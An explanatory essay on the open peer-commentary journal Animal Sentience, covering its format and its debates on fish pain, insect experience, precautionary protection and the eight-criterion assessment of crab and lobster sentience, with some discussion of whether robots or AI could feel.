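# Animal Sentience: the open peer-commentary journal and its debates on sentience in animals and AI

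## How the journal began and how its commentary format works

*Animal Sentience* is a free online academic journal about what nonhuman animals feel and think. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has edited it since its first volume appeared in 2016, and WellBeing International, an animal-welfare organisation, publishes it. Unlike most journals, it publishes each main article (a "target article") with short signed replies by other specialists ("open peer commentary"), which the author then answers. The article, commentaries and answers form a "thread".

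Nearly all the threads are about animals, such as fish, octopuses, insects, chickens, sheep, dogs and elephants. One from 2023 is about plants. Only one target article has AI in its title, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch used it in 2025 to open a debate on his book *The Edge of Sentience*.

*Animal Sentience*'s *About This Journal* describes the subject as including both sentience, the capacity to feel, including pain and pleasure, and sapience, the capacity to think. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a dye mark on an animal where only a mirror will reveal it, then watches whether the animal uses the mirror to inspect the mark. Rowlands (2016), in *Are animals persons?*, takes passing to require a thought of the form "This is me!", so the test bears on sapience. An animal that fails could still feel pain, and so be sentient. Harnad prefers "sentience" to "consciousness", which he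 calls a weasel-word because it means too many things to too many people. Harnad (2025), in *Pondering “consciousness”*, counts a being as sentient if at least some of its states feel like something to it.

### An editor who brought his own format

Harnad had edited a commentary journal before. He founded *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (BBS) in 1978 and ran it for more than two decades. In *The other-minds problem in other species*, a lecture to animal-behaviour researchers, Harnad (2018) said that BBS accepted a target article only if the referees and the editor thought it important enough for a dozen or two specialists to write commentaries of roughly 1,000 words each. An article in the first volume by the psychologist David Premack, on whether chimpanzees can tell what others have in mind, drew 43 commentaries.

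Harnad had sworn off editing after BBS, but he returned because of the subject. In *Doing the Right Thing* (Bekoff and Harnad, 2015), an interview with the animal-behaviour researcher Marc Bekoff, he said that the animal research he published in BBS had troubled him morally throughout his time there. Andrew Rowan, a long-time BBS commentator, then invited him to edit a journal on animal sentience for the Humane Society's Institute for Science and Policy, and Harnad accepted at once, without pay. He was openly an advocate from the start, and said in the interview that he hoped the journal's findings would help end "the greatest moral shame of our own species".

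The Institute was an affiliate of the Humane Society of the United States, a large animal-protection organisation. According to the launch notice, *New journal Animal Sentience on the other minds problem*, the Institute's sponsorship let the journal operate without fees. WellBeing International later became the publisher and now covers all the costs. The journal is free to publish in and to read, and its standard licence lets anyone reuse an article with credit.

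Harnad's one substantial change to the BBS model was to publish commentaries continuously. In *A message from Stevan Harnad about his new journal* (Harnad, 2016), he told BBS readers that commentaries would appear one by one as he accepted them, rather than in a single batch as in BBS, and that a thread could run for as long as anyone had something to say. Commentators can therefore answer each other as well as the target article. However, a thread has no natural end, and someone who reads a target article in its first week may see it before any objections appear.

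### From submission to response

Rowlands's article is a fair example of those the journal opens to commentary. Rowlands, a philosopher at the University of Miami, argued that many more animals are persons than people usually suppose, because having any experience at all brings the self-awareness that personhood requires. In his view, an animal in pain is already aware that the pain is its own.

Under Animal Sentience's *Guidelines for Authors and Commentators*, a piece like this should be 5,000 to 10,000 words long, with as little jargon as possible and numbered headings so commentators can refer to them. In a cover letter, the author makes the case for inviting commentary and lists possible commentators from several disciplines. Harnad then picks four to six referees. They judge whether the article is sound and whether it matters enough, which under the journal's *Policies* means that commentary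 on it should be likely to help the field. Harnad combines their reports in a letter to the author, explaining what to revise and whether the referees will see the new version.

After publishing an article, the editors call for commentaries. In Rowlands's article, the call appears at the foot of the first page. The editors invite some commentators, and anyone else may submit. A commentary runs to about 500 to 1,000 words. The editors check it for relevance and soundness, and send it to one or two experts only if they are unsure about its soundness. They accept most submissions, reject those that are abusive, unscholarly or off-topic, and try to post accepted commentaries within seven days.

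The author of a target article can reply directly beneath a commentary or publish a separate response. Harnad did both in the thread on his inaugural editorial. His reply to the first commentary, by Marthe Kiley-Worthington, who studies mammal behaviour, appears beneath her text, and his separate response is its own item. A joint response to many commentaries is normally 3,000 to 5,000 words long and should not exceed half the length of the target article. Writers may also submit an article-length summary, or précis, of a recent book to the same process, which is how Birch's book was included.

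In a citation such as 30(20), the number outside the brackets is the thread, counted from the journal's beginning, and the number inside is the item's place in that thread. Thread 30 is about the lessons of COVID-19. Its target article, by David Wiebers and Valery Feigin, is 30(1), so 30(20) is the nineteenth commentary. Wiebers and Feigin's response came after 28 commentaries and is 30(30). An item's year can be much later than its thread's. Thread 36, on the welfare of fish in zoos and aquariums, opened in 2024 and was still adding items in 2026. Early articles also carry an older number on the page itself. For example, Rowlands's 10(1) is headed 2016.101.

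By the end of 2025 the thread numbers had reached 38. The journal's contents list shows twelve threads in 2016 but only one a year from 2021 to 2023. The subjects include jealousy in dogs, animal suicide, the rehabilitation of Asian elephants and a vet's duty to report abuse. WellBeing International's *Illuminating Animal and Plant Sentience* (2024) gives the number of commentaries per thread as "often 40 or more", which is true of the early thread on fish pain but seems high as a general figure. The plant article had drawn 30 responses by then, and Harnad's editorial drew two commentaries.

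### The other-minds problem

That editorial, *Animal sentience* (Harnad, 2016), sets out what philosophers call the other-minds problem, which underlies everything else in the journal. Harnad starts from the fact that people can feel only their own feelings and have to infer everyone else's from behaviour, unless the others can say what they feel. Harnad thinks the problem is fairly minor among humans, because people can talk and are good at reading each other's faces and movements, and brain imaging helps with patients who cannot speak. Other species cannot talk, and most are very unlike us. Getting the answer wrong also matters because a being that feels can be hurt.

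In his 2018 lecture, Harnad argued that if people wrongly decide that fish do not feel, the fish bear the consequences. Philosophers usually treat the question of whether others feel as a puzzle for the person making the inference. Harnad did not claim that anyone could prove whether fish feel. Nobody can prove that another human feels either, and science in general settles for what is highly probable on the evidence.

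The lecture also separates nociception from pain. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli and its response to them, while pain is the feeling of being hurt. When a hand touches a hot pan, nociception makes it start to pull back before the burn hurts. For Harnad, this is one case of a general distinction between doing and feeling. Others apply the same distinction to machines. *Could a robot feel pain?* (Sharkey, 2024), for example, begins from the point that a reflex response to an unpleasant stimulus is not yet pain.

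Both commentators on the editorial disputed part of it. In *Nonhuman mind-reading ability*, Kiley-Worthington (2016) denied that humans are the best readers of other minds. She reported that horses, elephants and big cats pick up her intentions from her muscle tension, posture and gaze direction. She also reported that a person who has just heard that a horse bites is more likely to get bitten, because the horse notices the fear. Harnad conceded the point about nonverbal skill but maintained that language gives humans the advantage, because it lets them convey anything they have in mind.

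The other objection goes deeper, I think it is fair to say, than a dispute over who reads minds best.

 

Racine (2016), in *The grounds for animal subjectivity and intersubjectivity*, argued that the editorial separates mind and behaviour too sharply, and that the two are intrinsically related. Harnad's distinction does have a drawback, because a sceptic can use it to dismiss any behaviour, however telling, as mere doing. But without some such distinction, nobody could ask whether a machine that acts as if it feels really feels.

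Harnad had asked that question years earlier. In the editorial he contrasts animals with machines, complaining that people with an interest in using animals treat them "more like feelingless machines than as sentient organisms". But *Can a machine be conscious?* (Harnad, 2003) defines a machine as any causal physical system. Humans are machines by that definition, so some machines feel, and the remaining question is which kinds do. He thought that a robot able to pass the Turing Test could probably feel, though nobody could ever be sure that it did or explain how or why. His version of the test is much stricter than a convincing conversation, because the robot would have to do everything people can do, indistinguishably from the way they do it. In 2015 he considered that light years away.

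Short of that, he sees little reason to credit machines with feeling. Harnad (2022), in *Dale Jamieson on sentience and “agency”*, wrote that people can interpret thermostats, robots, microbes and plants as agents, but that apparent choice or autonomy does not warrant moral consideration without evidence of feeling. In *An Interview with Professor Harnad* he pointed out that speech does not prove feeling either, since someone who says "that hurts" could be pretending, or could be a robot that feels nothing. A talking machine has the behaviour that he trusts most in humans, but it lacks a body and brain like ours, which help make that trust reasonable.

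His openness to a feeling robot depends on multiple realisability, the idea that differently built systems can produce the same mental state. Birds are one example. The neurobiologist Brian Key, whose 2016 target article denied that fish feel pain, accepted that birds do, although they lack the brain structures on which he based his argument about mammals. If birds do feel pain, a missing brain structure does not by itself show that feeling is absent. In all three of the debates that follow, contributors disagree about how far the idea extends to fish, crabs or computers.

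### How far to trust the format

The main advantage of open peer commentary is that the journal publishes signed objections alongside the article they address. The author must answer them publicly or let readers see that they went unanswered. When an article appears in an ordinary journal, objections to it may be published years later in other journals, some of them behind paywalls.

Four to six referees review each target article, but the editors may accept a commentary without outside review. A commentary is therefore best read as a specialist's signed opinion, and any finding it reports is only as reliable as the study behind it. A count of commentaries for and against is not a poll of the field, because the commentators are people whom the editors invited or who cared enough to write.

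The publisher is a more serious worry. WellBeing International exists to promote animal welfare, and its president, Andrew Rowan, is the journal's associate editor. He was also the first author of thread 31's target article, on the history, science and politics of animal sentience. The journal's sympathies are explicit. Its *Aims & Scope* include building bridges between science and advocacy, and its *Publishing Ethics and Malpractice* rules out studies in which animals come to harm. The rule is defensible, but it means a new experiment involving, for example, painful injections would have to be published elsewhere.

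According to its home page, Animal Sentience "retains editorial independence from its publisher", and its editor-in-chief and editorial board have no affiliation with that organisation. The page also discloses the associate editor's position. Editors must step aside when they have a conflict of interest, and the ethics policy counts personal convictions as a possible conflict. Taken literally, this would bar Harnad from handling most of what he publishes, but in practice each editor decides whether to step aside.

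The journal's record is better evidence of its openness to dissent than its policies are. Thread 31 went through open commentary like any other. One commentator objected that animal sentience is hard to define in a way researchers can use, and Rowan, D'Silva and colleagues (2023) had to work out a definition in their response, *Defining and Exploring Animal Sentience*. Stronger evidence comes from the first volume, in which the journal, despite having an animal-protection sponsor, published a full target article by Key arguing that fish feel no pain, and then his three responses to critics.

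## Fish pain and the burden of proof, 2016 to 2018

Brian Key, whose denial of fish pain the journal published in its first year, studies how brains grow and regenerate at the University of Queensland. Key (2016), in *Why fish do not feel pain*, starts with a complaint about evidence. Only humans can report pain, so researchers infer it in other animals from behaviour, and Key thought many of the behavioural tests were unreliable. He proposed to look at brains instead. His argument goes roughly like this:

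1. In humans, feeling pain depends on the cortex, the layered outer part of the brain, and especially on its somatosensory, insular, anterior cingulate and prefrontal areas.
2. These areas can do the job because of how their layers, local circuits and long-range connections fit together. The wiring lets the brain amplify a signal and share it widely, and Key thinks nobody feels anything unless both happen.
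3. Among vertebrates, the same function needs the same kind of structure. Smell, for example, depends on similar clusters of nerve endings in fish and in people. A vertebrate without the structures for pain therefore cannot feel pain.
4. Fish lack those structures.

The conclusion follows if all four steps are true. Fish do lack a mammal-style cortex, so most of the dispute was about whether another part of the fish brain could perform the same function. The thread gained 46 further items, all but one from 2016. Three were replies by Key, and few of the commentators agreed with him.

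### Could another structure do the work?

Three papers from 2016 relied on multiple realisability. Seth, in *Why fish pain cannot and should not be ruled out*, pointed out that consciousness in non-mammals, if it exists, may depend on different mechanisms from ours. Elwood, in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, noted that many animals see well with completely different eyes and nervous systems. Dinets, in *No cortex, no cry*, compared Key's reasoning to deciding that crickets are deaf because they don't have human ears.

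Key (2016), in *Going beyond just-so stories*, replied that he had never required a human cortex. He had listed features he thought necessary for a vertebrate to feel pain, without claiming they were sufficient, and any species might turn out to have them. He cited studies in which the auditory forebrain of songbirds, which have no cortex, worked much like a mammal's auditory cortex, but he left open whether songbirds are aware of what they sing. In response to a commentator's analogy that jets fly without propellers, Key asked where the engine was in a fish's brainstem and how it worked, since nobody had proposed a circuit.

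That is a fair complaint, but ignorance about mechanisms also weakens Key's argument. Haikonen (2016), in *On the sentience of fish*, observed that the brain areas Key lists are also active when a person is not in pain. They may handle the reaction to pain while something else produces the feeling. We can't tell whether a fish's brain could contain that something else without knowing what it is.

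The analogies also have a weakness. Anyone can check that a cricket hears by making a noise and watching it react, but the two sides disagree about what a fish's reaction proves about pain.

Striedter (2016) raised a more anatomical objection in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*. Fish can still swim after losing the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, whereas damage to the motor cortex paralyses primates. Striedter suggested that lower regions might also handle pain in fish. Key answered that the circuits for rhythmic movement are in the brainstem and spinal cord of all vertebrates. Even a cat with a severed spinal cord can make walking movements if a harness holds it up. He thought species differ mainly in how much control the higher regions have.

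Key may well be right about walking, but the example helps his opponents. If the cortex took control of an old system for movement, it could also have taken control of an old system for feeling. In *Insect consciousness* (2016), part of a later thread on insects, the philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron discuss a similar suggestion by Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg. They write that an animal with a damaged cortex is not the same as one that never had a cortex. Evidence from injured humans may therefore have little bearing on fish.

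In the ironically titled *Why babies do not feel pain*, Segner (2016) argued that brain structure and function are not linked as simply as Key supposes. A newborn's cortex is still developing, and babies, like fish, can't report pain, so a strict version of Key's test might imply that babies don't feel it. Key could answer that babies are growing the right structures, but he would then have to say how developed those structures must be.

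### What fish do when something hurts them

Many commentators thought Key had dismissed behavioural evidence too quickly. Donald Broom, an animal-welfare scientist at Cambridge, cited zebrafish that learn from fear. Lynne Sneddon, one of the first researchers to find nociceptors in fish, co-wrote *Anthropomorphic denial of fish pain* with Matthew Leach. Key called much of the behavioural case a collection of just-so stories. He pointed out that a rodent's spinal cord can control the position of a leg to avoid electric shocks even when cut off from the brain. In humans, too, some placebo effects and learned responses to pain occur without awareness.

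Some commentators supported Key. Rose (2016), in *Pain in fish*, agreed with him about the anatomy and thought fish behaviour also supported his view. Fish behave almost normally after researchers implant transmitters in them, and Rose saw little sign of pain in studies of hooked fish. Stuart Derbyshire also sided with Key in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*.

Rose's evidence is useful, but it does not fit well with Key's approach. If a fish's struggling is weak evidence of pain because a reflex could cause it, then its calm is also weak evidence that it feels no pain, since an injured animal may benefit from not showing pain.

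### Who has to prove what

Key's later replies concentrated on the burden of proof. The last, *Burden of proof lies with proposer of celestial teapot hypothesis*, took its teapot from Bertrand Russell, who said that nobody could disprove that a small china teapot orbits the sun, but that this was no reason to believe it. Key compared fish pain to the teapot and argued that anyone who believed that fish feel pain had to produce the evidence.

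Klein and Barron traced this attitude to Morgan's Canon, a rule from early animal psychology that researchers should not credit an animal with a "higher" mental process if a "lower" one would explain its behaviour. They objected that the rule supports the sceptic's case only if feeling counts as higher. If feeling is old and widespread, as they believe, it may be one of the simpler things a brain does. They also noted that Morgan later allowed appeals to higher processes when there was independent evidence for them.

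The teapot is a poor comparison because there is no reason to expect one in orbit, whereas fish have nociceptors and share ancestors with animals that certainly feel pain. Key was right that anyone who asserts fish pain owes evidence. But "fish do not feel pain" also needs evidence, and it is a much stronger claim than "nobody has shown that they do". The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker wrote three commentaries in the thread, and the second argued that Key had not adequately answered his many critics.

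Some critics attacked Key's motives. His article opens with the trouble that a belief in fish pain could cause for the fishing industry, and Haikonen accused him of inferring how things are from a view of how they ought to be. Jones (2018), in a commentary also called *Fish sentience denial*, called this sort of reasoning bad faith. Key's views on fishing have no bearing on whether his anatomical claims are correct. Critics could also question the motives of many who believe in fish pain, since they have campaigned for animals.

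### The zebrafish dispute of 2018

The two sides disagreed again about an experiment on zebrafish larvae. Javier Lopez-Luna, Sneddon and others had put five-day-old larvae in dilute acetic acid and found that they swam less. Adding aspirin, morphine or lidocaine to the water prevented the drop. Ben Diggles and thirteen co-authors, including Key and Rose, published a critique. Sneddon, Lopez-Luna and colleagues (2018) replied in a target article, *Fish sentience denial*, and accused such critics of misunderstanding the methods.

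Diggles's group said the experimenters had not reported enough about the water for readers to interpret the effect of the acid. Sneddon's group supplied more measurements and pointed to a second experiment that used heat instead of acid and gave the same result. The critics also called the drug doses high. Sneddon's group replied that the highest morphine dose was comparable to doses that one of the critics, E. Don Stevens, had used in his own research.

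The critics also pointed out that a separate laboratory had found that acid made larvae swim more. Sneddon and colleagues explained that this laboratory had mainly tested weaker acid, between 0.0025% and 0.025%, while activity drops only at about 0.1% and above. Larvae in both studies swam more at 0.01%, so the results agreed.

Sneddon's group made the stronger case on these details, which concern whether the experiment worked. But even a successful experiment of this kind would not show that the larvae felt pain, because lidocaine blocks nerve signals and would stop a reflex just as well as a feeling. The group itself asked whether the larvae were in pain or merely showing a reflex, and wanted further tests before deciding.

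A goldfish experiment in the same article is stronger evidence. Goldfish avoid a part of the tank where they have received a shock, even if they used to find food there. After three days they start to trade off their hunger against the risk of another shock. A simple reflex wouldn't produce that pattern, because the fish has to combine its memory of the shock with its current hunger.

Even so, the invertebrate physiologist Shelley Adamo was unconvinced. She argued in her commentary that complex learning, pain behaviour and pain as a motive don't prove that fish feel, because robots can already emulate all three without any inner experience. She thought zebrafish brains might provide better evidence, if researchers found activity there resembling the patterns that accompany sentience in humans.

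### Robot fish and a walking robot

Adamo's argument had a precedent in Key's thread. In *Robot fish do not need sentience*, Chella (2016) described robots that swim like fish. Their simple controllers rely on the interaction between the body and the water and do nothing that resembles thinking. Chella took this to support Key, because if a robot can manage without sentience, it is hard to say what sentience would add.

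Key welcomed the point but noted Chella's caution that robot fish are not real fish. He added the example of computer models of the human brain that can remember, recognise images and reason. He argued that if these models are not conscious, complex behaviour does not require awareness.

The "if" matters because nobody had shown that the models felt nothing. That is a reasonable assumption about a robot fish, but a robot fish does far less than a goldfish. The argument would also cast doubt on sentience in humans, who do feel, because it is just as hard to say what sentience adds to their behaviour.

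Haikonen's commentary discusses only Key's reasoning and the unknown mechanism of pain. It makes no comparison with conscious machines, although he has written three books about them.

A more sophisticated robot appeared in the thread on insects. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, argued that the most basic kind of experience doesn't come from the cortex. Cortical damage can change what people are aware of, they said, but damage to the midbrain, an older region below the cortex, threatens their capacity to be aware of anything. Following Merker, they proposed that the midbrain and connected structures combine information from the senses with information about the body's needs to form a single model of the animal in its surroundings, which the animal uses to decide what to do next.

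Klein and Barron then argued that an insect's brain does the same job with different parts. One region tracks where the insect is and how it is moving, another supports learning, and others adjust its behaviour when it is hungry or tired. A honeybee's brain has fewer than a million neurons and a human's has about 86 billion, but they think organisation matters more than number. If they are right, Key focused on the wrong part of the brain, because all vertebrates have the midbrain system, including lampreys, which are primitive jawless fish.

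Klein and Barron argued that nematode worms, jellyfish, plants and, "as far as we know", every existing artifact lack subjective experience. Nematodes have a centralised nervous system and can learn, but they cannot locate themselves in space, and a hungry worm wanders at random instead of going back to where it last found food.

Holk Cruse and Malte Schilling, who study and model insect movement, doubted that Klein and Barron's criteria for subjective experience would exclude machines. In *No proof for subjective experience in insects* (2016), they described reaCog, a network that controls a six-legged robot. It selects actions, navigates, learns and has an internal model of its own body. It can also plan ahead and invent solutions, which nobody had yet shown in insects. Cruse and Schilling said that reaCog should have subjective experience by those criteria.

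Cruse and Schilling meant the robot to show that nobody can infer a feeling from a function, and they did not conclude that it has feelings. They also gave a human example. Volunteers learned to press a button when they saw a single square, but not when they saw a pair of squares on either side of its position. The experimenters then flashed the single square for about 30 milliseconds, followed by the pair. The volunteers reported seeing only the pair, yet they pressed the button.

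This is a stronger challenge than Chella's because the robot meets a stated standard instead of merely looking lifelike. Klein and Barron answered only in general terms, saying that the relevant functions should be closely tied to problems animals faced in evolution, such as moving under their own control. A walking robot faces that problem too, so they would need to explain why an evolutionary history matters. They agreed that behaviour alone will never distinguish animals that feel from those that don't, and asked for studies of how brains produce that behaviour.

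### Birch's precautionary principle

By 2017, studies of brains and behaviour had not settled whether fish feel pain. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed in a target article that lawmakers should not wait for an answer. In *Refining the precautionary framework*, Birch (2017) replied to the first round of commentaries and restated his three-part proposal.

Under the principle, when animals face serious threats to their welfare, "a lack of full scientific certainty" about their sentience "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect them.

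Birch applies the evidential bar to orders, which are large biological groups of animals such as the decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives). An order qualifies if a sound experiment provides statistically significant evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species.

The duty to act then requires animal-protection law to cover every order that qualifies. Birch left the exact protections open, but added in his reply that they should include cost-effective safeguards wherever people use or handle the animals.

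Whether one indicator in one species is too lax a standard depends largely on what counts as an indicator. Nociceptors and reflexes don't count. Birch wants evidence that an animal combines information about an injury with information about its other needs or its surroundings, and responds flexibly. The goldfish weighing hunger against shock is a good example.

Several commentators still wanted at least two indicators, in case an experiment turned out to be flawed, as had happened with crabs. Early studies suggested that opiates relieved crabs' pain, and a European scientific panel relied on those studies in 2005 when it recommended protecting decapods. Later researchers could not repeat the result in another species and suggested that the drug had merely left the crabs unable to move for a while. But Birch noted that the same laboratory had found new evidence of sentience, and governments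 had ignored it. He compromised by allowing urgent research instead of immediate protection where there is only one indicator. If the research finds nothing significant either way, the presumption favours protection.

Others thought the bar was too high. Simon Leadbeater wanted the law to presume that all animals are sentient, and Heather Browning wanted it to accept anecdotes from several reliable observers. Birch replied that nobody has a clear standard for proving that an animal is not sentient. He agreed that anecdotes can help scientists, but expected industry and campaigners to dispute each other's witnesses. He preferred a standard that both sides could accept in advance, even if it had drawbacks. He said that if scientists adopted a stricter threshold for statistical significance, some of the best evidence on crabs would fail it and researchers would have to repeat the experiments.

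Klein objected that precaution could justify both avoiding research on decapods and pursuing it as quickly as possible, since it might help cure cancer. Birch answered that his principle covers only risks to animal welfare, and that bringing decapods under the law would regulate the research, not ban it.

Adamo had brought up machines in this debate too, citing an artificial neural network called MoNETA. With 32 million simulated neurons, it had learned to guide a small robotic rat through a water maze. She took this as evidence that some kinds of learning that people treat as signs of sentience can happen without it. Birch was less sure that MoNETA lacked sentience. He thought AI systems might reach human-level intelligence by the end of the century, and that people might then widely accept them as sentient after failing to recognise sentience in earlier systems. He declined to extend his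 principle to AI, calling that "a different debate for another occasion".

Birch's reply blocks Adamo's inference, but it makes an indicator's error rate hard to measure. To find out how often an indicator wrongly suggests feeling, researchers would need cases where they know that feeling is absent, and MoNETA can't be one of them if they aren't sure about it. Birch did exclude robots simply programmed to act hurt, since they don't weigh an injury against anything else, but that doesn't help with machines that learn.

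Wrongly concluding that an animal feels pain is a less serious mistake for lawmakers than for scientists. Key asked whether anyone had shown that fish feel pain, and put the burden of proof on those who said yes. Birch asked how much evidence should be enough to protect an animal, which depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. A person could agree with Key that nobody has proved fish pain and still support protecting fish. According to Jones, people kill at least twelve times as many fish each year as there are people alive, so wrongly denying that fish feel pain could mean suffering on an enormous scale. Wrongly concluding that they do would mostly lead to expense and paperwork, although Adamo added the distress of people who struggle to protect animals that may feel nothing.

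Key had warned that precaution could have "catastrophic effects", including for the fishing industry. Birch's requirement that measures be cost-effective partly addresses that worry. It also allows an industry to argue that any particular measure costs too much.

Birch used decapods as his test case. Hermit crabs had traded off electric shocks against other things they wanted, and shore crabs had learned to avoid a place where they received shocks. He thought there was a good case that decapods met the bar. Yet animal-welfare law in Britain, the European Union, the United States and most other countries did not cover them, and cooks could legally boil them alive.

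## Eight criteria for sentience: the crab and lobster debate of 2022

In 2020 the UK government asked a team that included Birch whether animal-welfare law should cover decapods and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), according to LSE's *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023). The team reported to the government in 2021 and published its method and findings on decapods in the journal a year later. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) sets out eight criteria for sentience, concentrating on pain. The framework counts how many criteria a group of animals meets, whereas Birch's 2017 principle required only one good indicator in one species.

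Crump and colleagues started from seven criteria for pain in a 1991 report for the Institute of Medical Ethics, usually cited as Smith and Boyd. They thought the list was too narrow in some places and too lenient in others. It was narrow because it was designed for vertebrates. The criteria included "higher" brain centres, ideally something like the human cortex, and receptors for opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine. An invertebrate might dampen pain with other chemicals, so Crump and colleagues accepted any compound that acts on the nervous system and has that effect. They also replaced "higher" brain centres with ones that combine information from several senses.

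The lenient items concerned behaviour. Smith and Boyd counted any response that works like a human's response to pain, which would include simple reflexes. They also counted lasting reactions to harm, but even jellyfish, which have no central nervous system, can become more sensitive to something they have met before. In plain words, the new criteria are:

1. **Nociception.** The animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
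2. **Sensory integration.** Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. **Integrated nociception.** Nerve pathways connect the receptors to those parts of the brain.
4. **Analgesia.** Drugs such as painkillers, or the animal's own neurotransmitters, change its response to harm as they would if they were changing a bad feeling.
5. **Motivational trade-offs.** The animal weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that it measures both on a common scale.
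6. **Flexible self-protection.** It guards, rubs or tends the place where it is hurt, and varies what it does.
7. **Associative learning.** It learns to connect harm with a neutral signal, or learns a new way to avoid harm.
8. **Analgesia preference.** When injured, it learns to take a painkiller, prefers a place where it can get one, or puts the drug ahead of other needs.

Crump and colleagues said that none of the eight criteria proves sentience and that some are stronger evidence than others. Having nociceptors makes pain only slightly more likely, much as having eyes makes conscious vision slightly more likely. Seeking out a painkiller would be compelling evidence by itself.

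### From criteria to grades

For each criterion, the authors rate their confidence that a group of animals meets it. "Very high" confidence means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. "High" means they are convinced although some doubt remains, and "medium" means they have concerns about the quality of the studies. "Low" and "very low" mean there is little good evidence either way, so a low rating does not mean the animal lacks the trait.

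Only high and very high ratings count towards the grade. Seven or eight criteria amount to "very strong evidence" of sentience, five or six to "strong", three or four to "substantial" and two to "some". With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely", depending on whether researchers have looked for the other traits and found them missing. The authors think welfare law should treat animals that meet five or more criteria as sentient. They think it may still be reasonable to do so at three or four, for example if close relatives score higher.

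| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| True crabs | 5 (nociception, sensory integration, analgesia, self-protection, learning) | Strong |
| Hermit crabs and relatives | 3 (nociception, sensory integration, self-protection) | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish (astacids) | 3 (nociception, sensory integration, analgesia) | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 (nociception, sensory integration) | Some |
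| Caridean shrimps | 2 (nociception, sensory integration) | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 (nociception) | Unknown or unlikely |

The article's conclusion also calls the evidence for caridean shrimps substantial, but they meet only two criteria in its ratings. No decapod could have met more than six, because nobody had traced the pathways in criterion 3 or tested whether an injured decapod will seek out a painkiller.

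Some of the experiments on true crabs are quite good. In one, crabs received shocks in a lit chamber while control crabs received identical shocks in a dark one. A day later, the crabs shocked in the light took longer to go back into it than the controls, so the shocks alone can't explain their reluctance. In another, shore crabs injected with an irritant in one claw rubbed that claw with the other far more than crabs injected with salt water. But in a third experiment, shore crabs tried a shelter with shocks and a safe shelter on alternate trials, and later chose the safe one only 36 times out of 66, which is close to chance.

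### Shells and shocks

The 2022 article examined more closely the hermit-crab evidence that Birch had cited in 2017. Hermit crabs protect their soft abdomens with empty shells left by other animals. In 2009 Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood gave electric shocks to crabs in *Littorina* shells and to crabs in *Gibbula* shells, which hermit crabs like less. On average, the crabs left the *Littorina* shells at 17.7 volts and the *Gibbula* shells at 15.0 volts. If leaving the shell were a simple reflex, the quality of the shell should make no difference.

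The difference was barely significant. Appel and Elwood reported a probability of 0.0465 of getting such a result by chance, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Counting differences in either direction doubles the figure to 0.093, which most researchers would not accept as significant. But in a separate study where every crab received 8 volts, significantly fewer left the better shells.

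Even then, the two kinds of shell have different shapes, which might affect how much of the shock reaches the crab. A later experiment therefore varied the smell of the water instead. Crabs that could smell a predator were more likely to stay in their shells, even at 25 volts. But the undiluted smell of mussel, a possible food, had the same effect, so perhaps any strong smell makes hermit crabs less active. Crump and colleagues had only medium confidence in the evidence, and the trade-off does not count towards the hermit crabs' three criteria.

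### Why the advice covered every decapod

If lawmakers had followed the grades strictly, they might have protected crabs but not prawns. The team advised against this. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) explained that the grades largely reflect which animals scientists have chosen to study. Researchers have studied true crabs for decades but have barely looked at many shrimps. The team found no clear evidence that any decapod failed any criterion. There are also about 15,000 decapod species, and nobody demands separate proof for each mammal species, even though much of the evidence on mammals comes from laboratory rats.

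This is reasonable as a precaution, but penaeid shrimps are quite different from crabs. They belong to a different suborder, and the team has high confidence only that they have nociceptors, which it considers the weakest criterion. Whether they are sentient also matters a lot, since farms raised between 210 and 530 billion shrimps and prawns in 2017.

The government accepted the advice and amended a bill already before Parliament. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises all decapods and cephalopods as sentient and requires policymakers to have "all due regard" to their welfare. But the Act only leads to oversight of new legislation. When the team wrote about seafood later in 2022, the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which protects individual animals from mistreatment, still covered only vertebrates, so cooks could still boil lobsters alive. According to Crump and colleagues, boiling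 often takes more than two minutes to kill a large crustacean.

### Could it all happen without feeling?

Animal Sentience published 29 commentaries before the authors replied. One of the most sceptical was *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing*, by the animal-behaviour researcher Marian Stamp Dawkins (2022). She pointed out that many complex behaviours occur without sentience even in humans, and said that simple machines could easily meet all eight criteria. She suggested that animals might be like people in "unconscious mode".

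In their reply, *Animal sentience research*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had found no evidence that humans unconsciously weigh a risk of injury against a reward, direct flexible care to a wound or value painkillers in sophisticated ways. Animals that do these things are therefore doing something humans have not been shown to do unconsciously. Crump, Browning and colleagues agreed that even meeting all eight criteria would not make an animal's sentience certain.

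I think this reply is more convincing for learning than for injuries. Researchers have at least tested whether people can learn unconsciously. A 2021 study suggested that people cannot learn which action brings a reward from cues they don't consciously notice, although earlier work had suggested they can. For wounds and painkillers, the lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has done similar tests.

 

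Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues noted in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (2025) that decerebrate rats, whose higher brain regions surgeons have removed or disconnected, still protect themselves flexibly. Cats in the same condition can learn simple associations. Most researchers assume that these animals feel nothing, but Klein and Barron place basic experience in the midbrain, so their answer might depend on exactly where the surgeon cut.

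Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on both animals and artificial systems, proposed a more direct test in *Sentience criteria to persuade the reasonable sceptic* (2022). He argued that an ability may accompany feeling in humans without requiring it in other animals. He wanted researchers to compare how well an animal performs when it feels a stimulus and when it processes the stimulus without feeling it.

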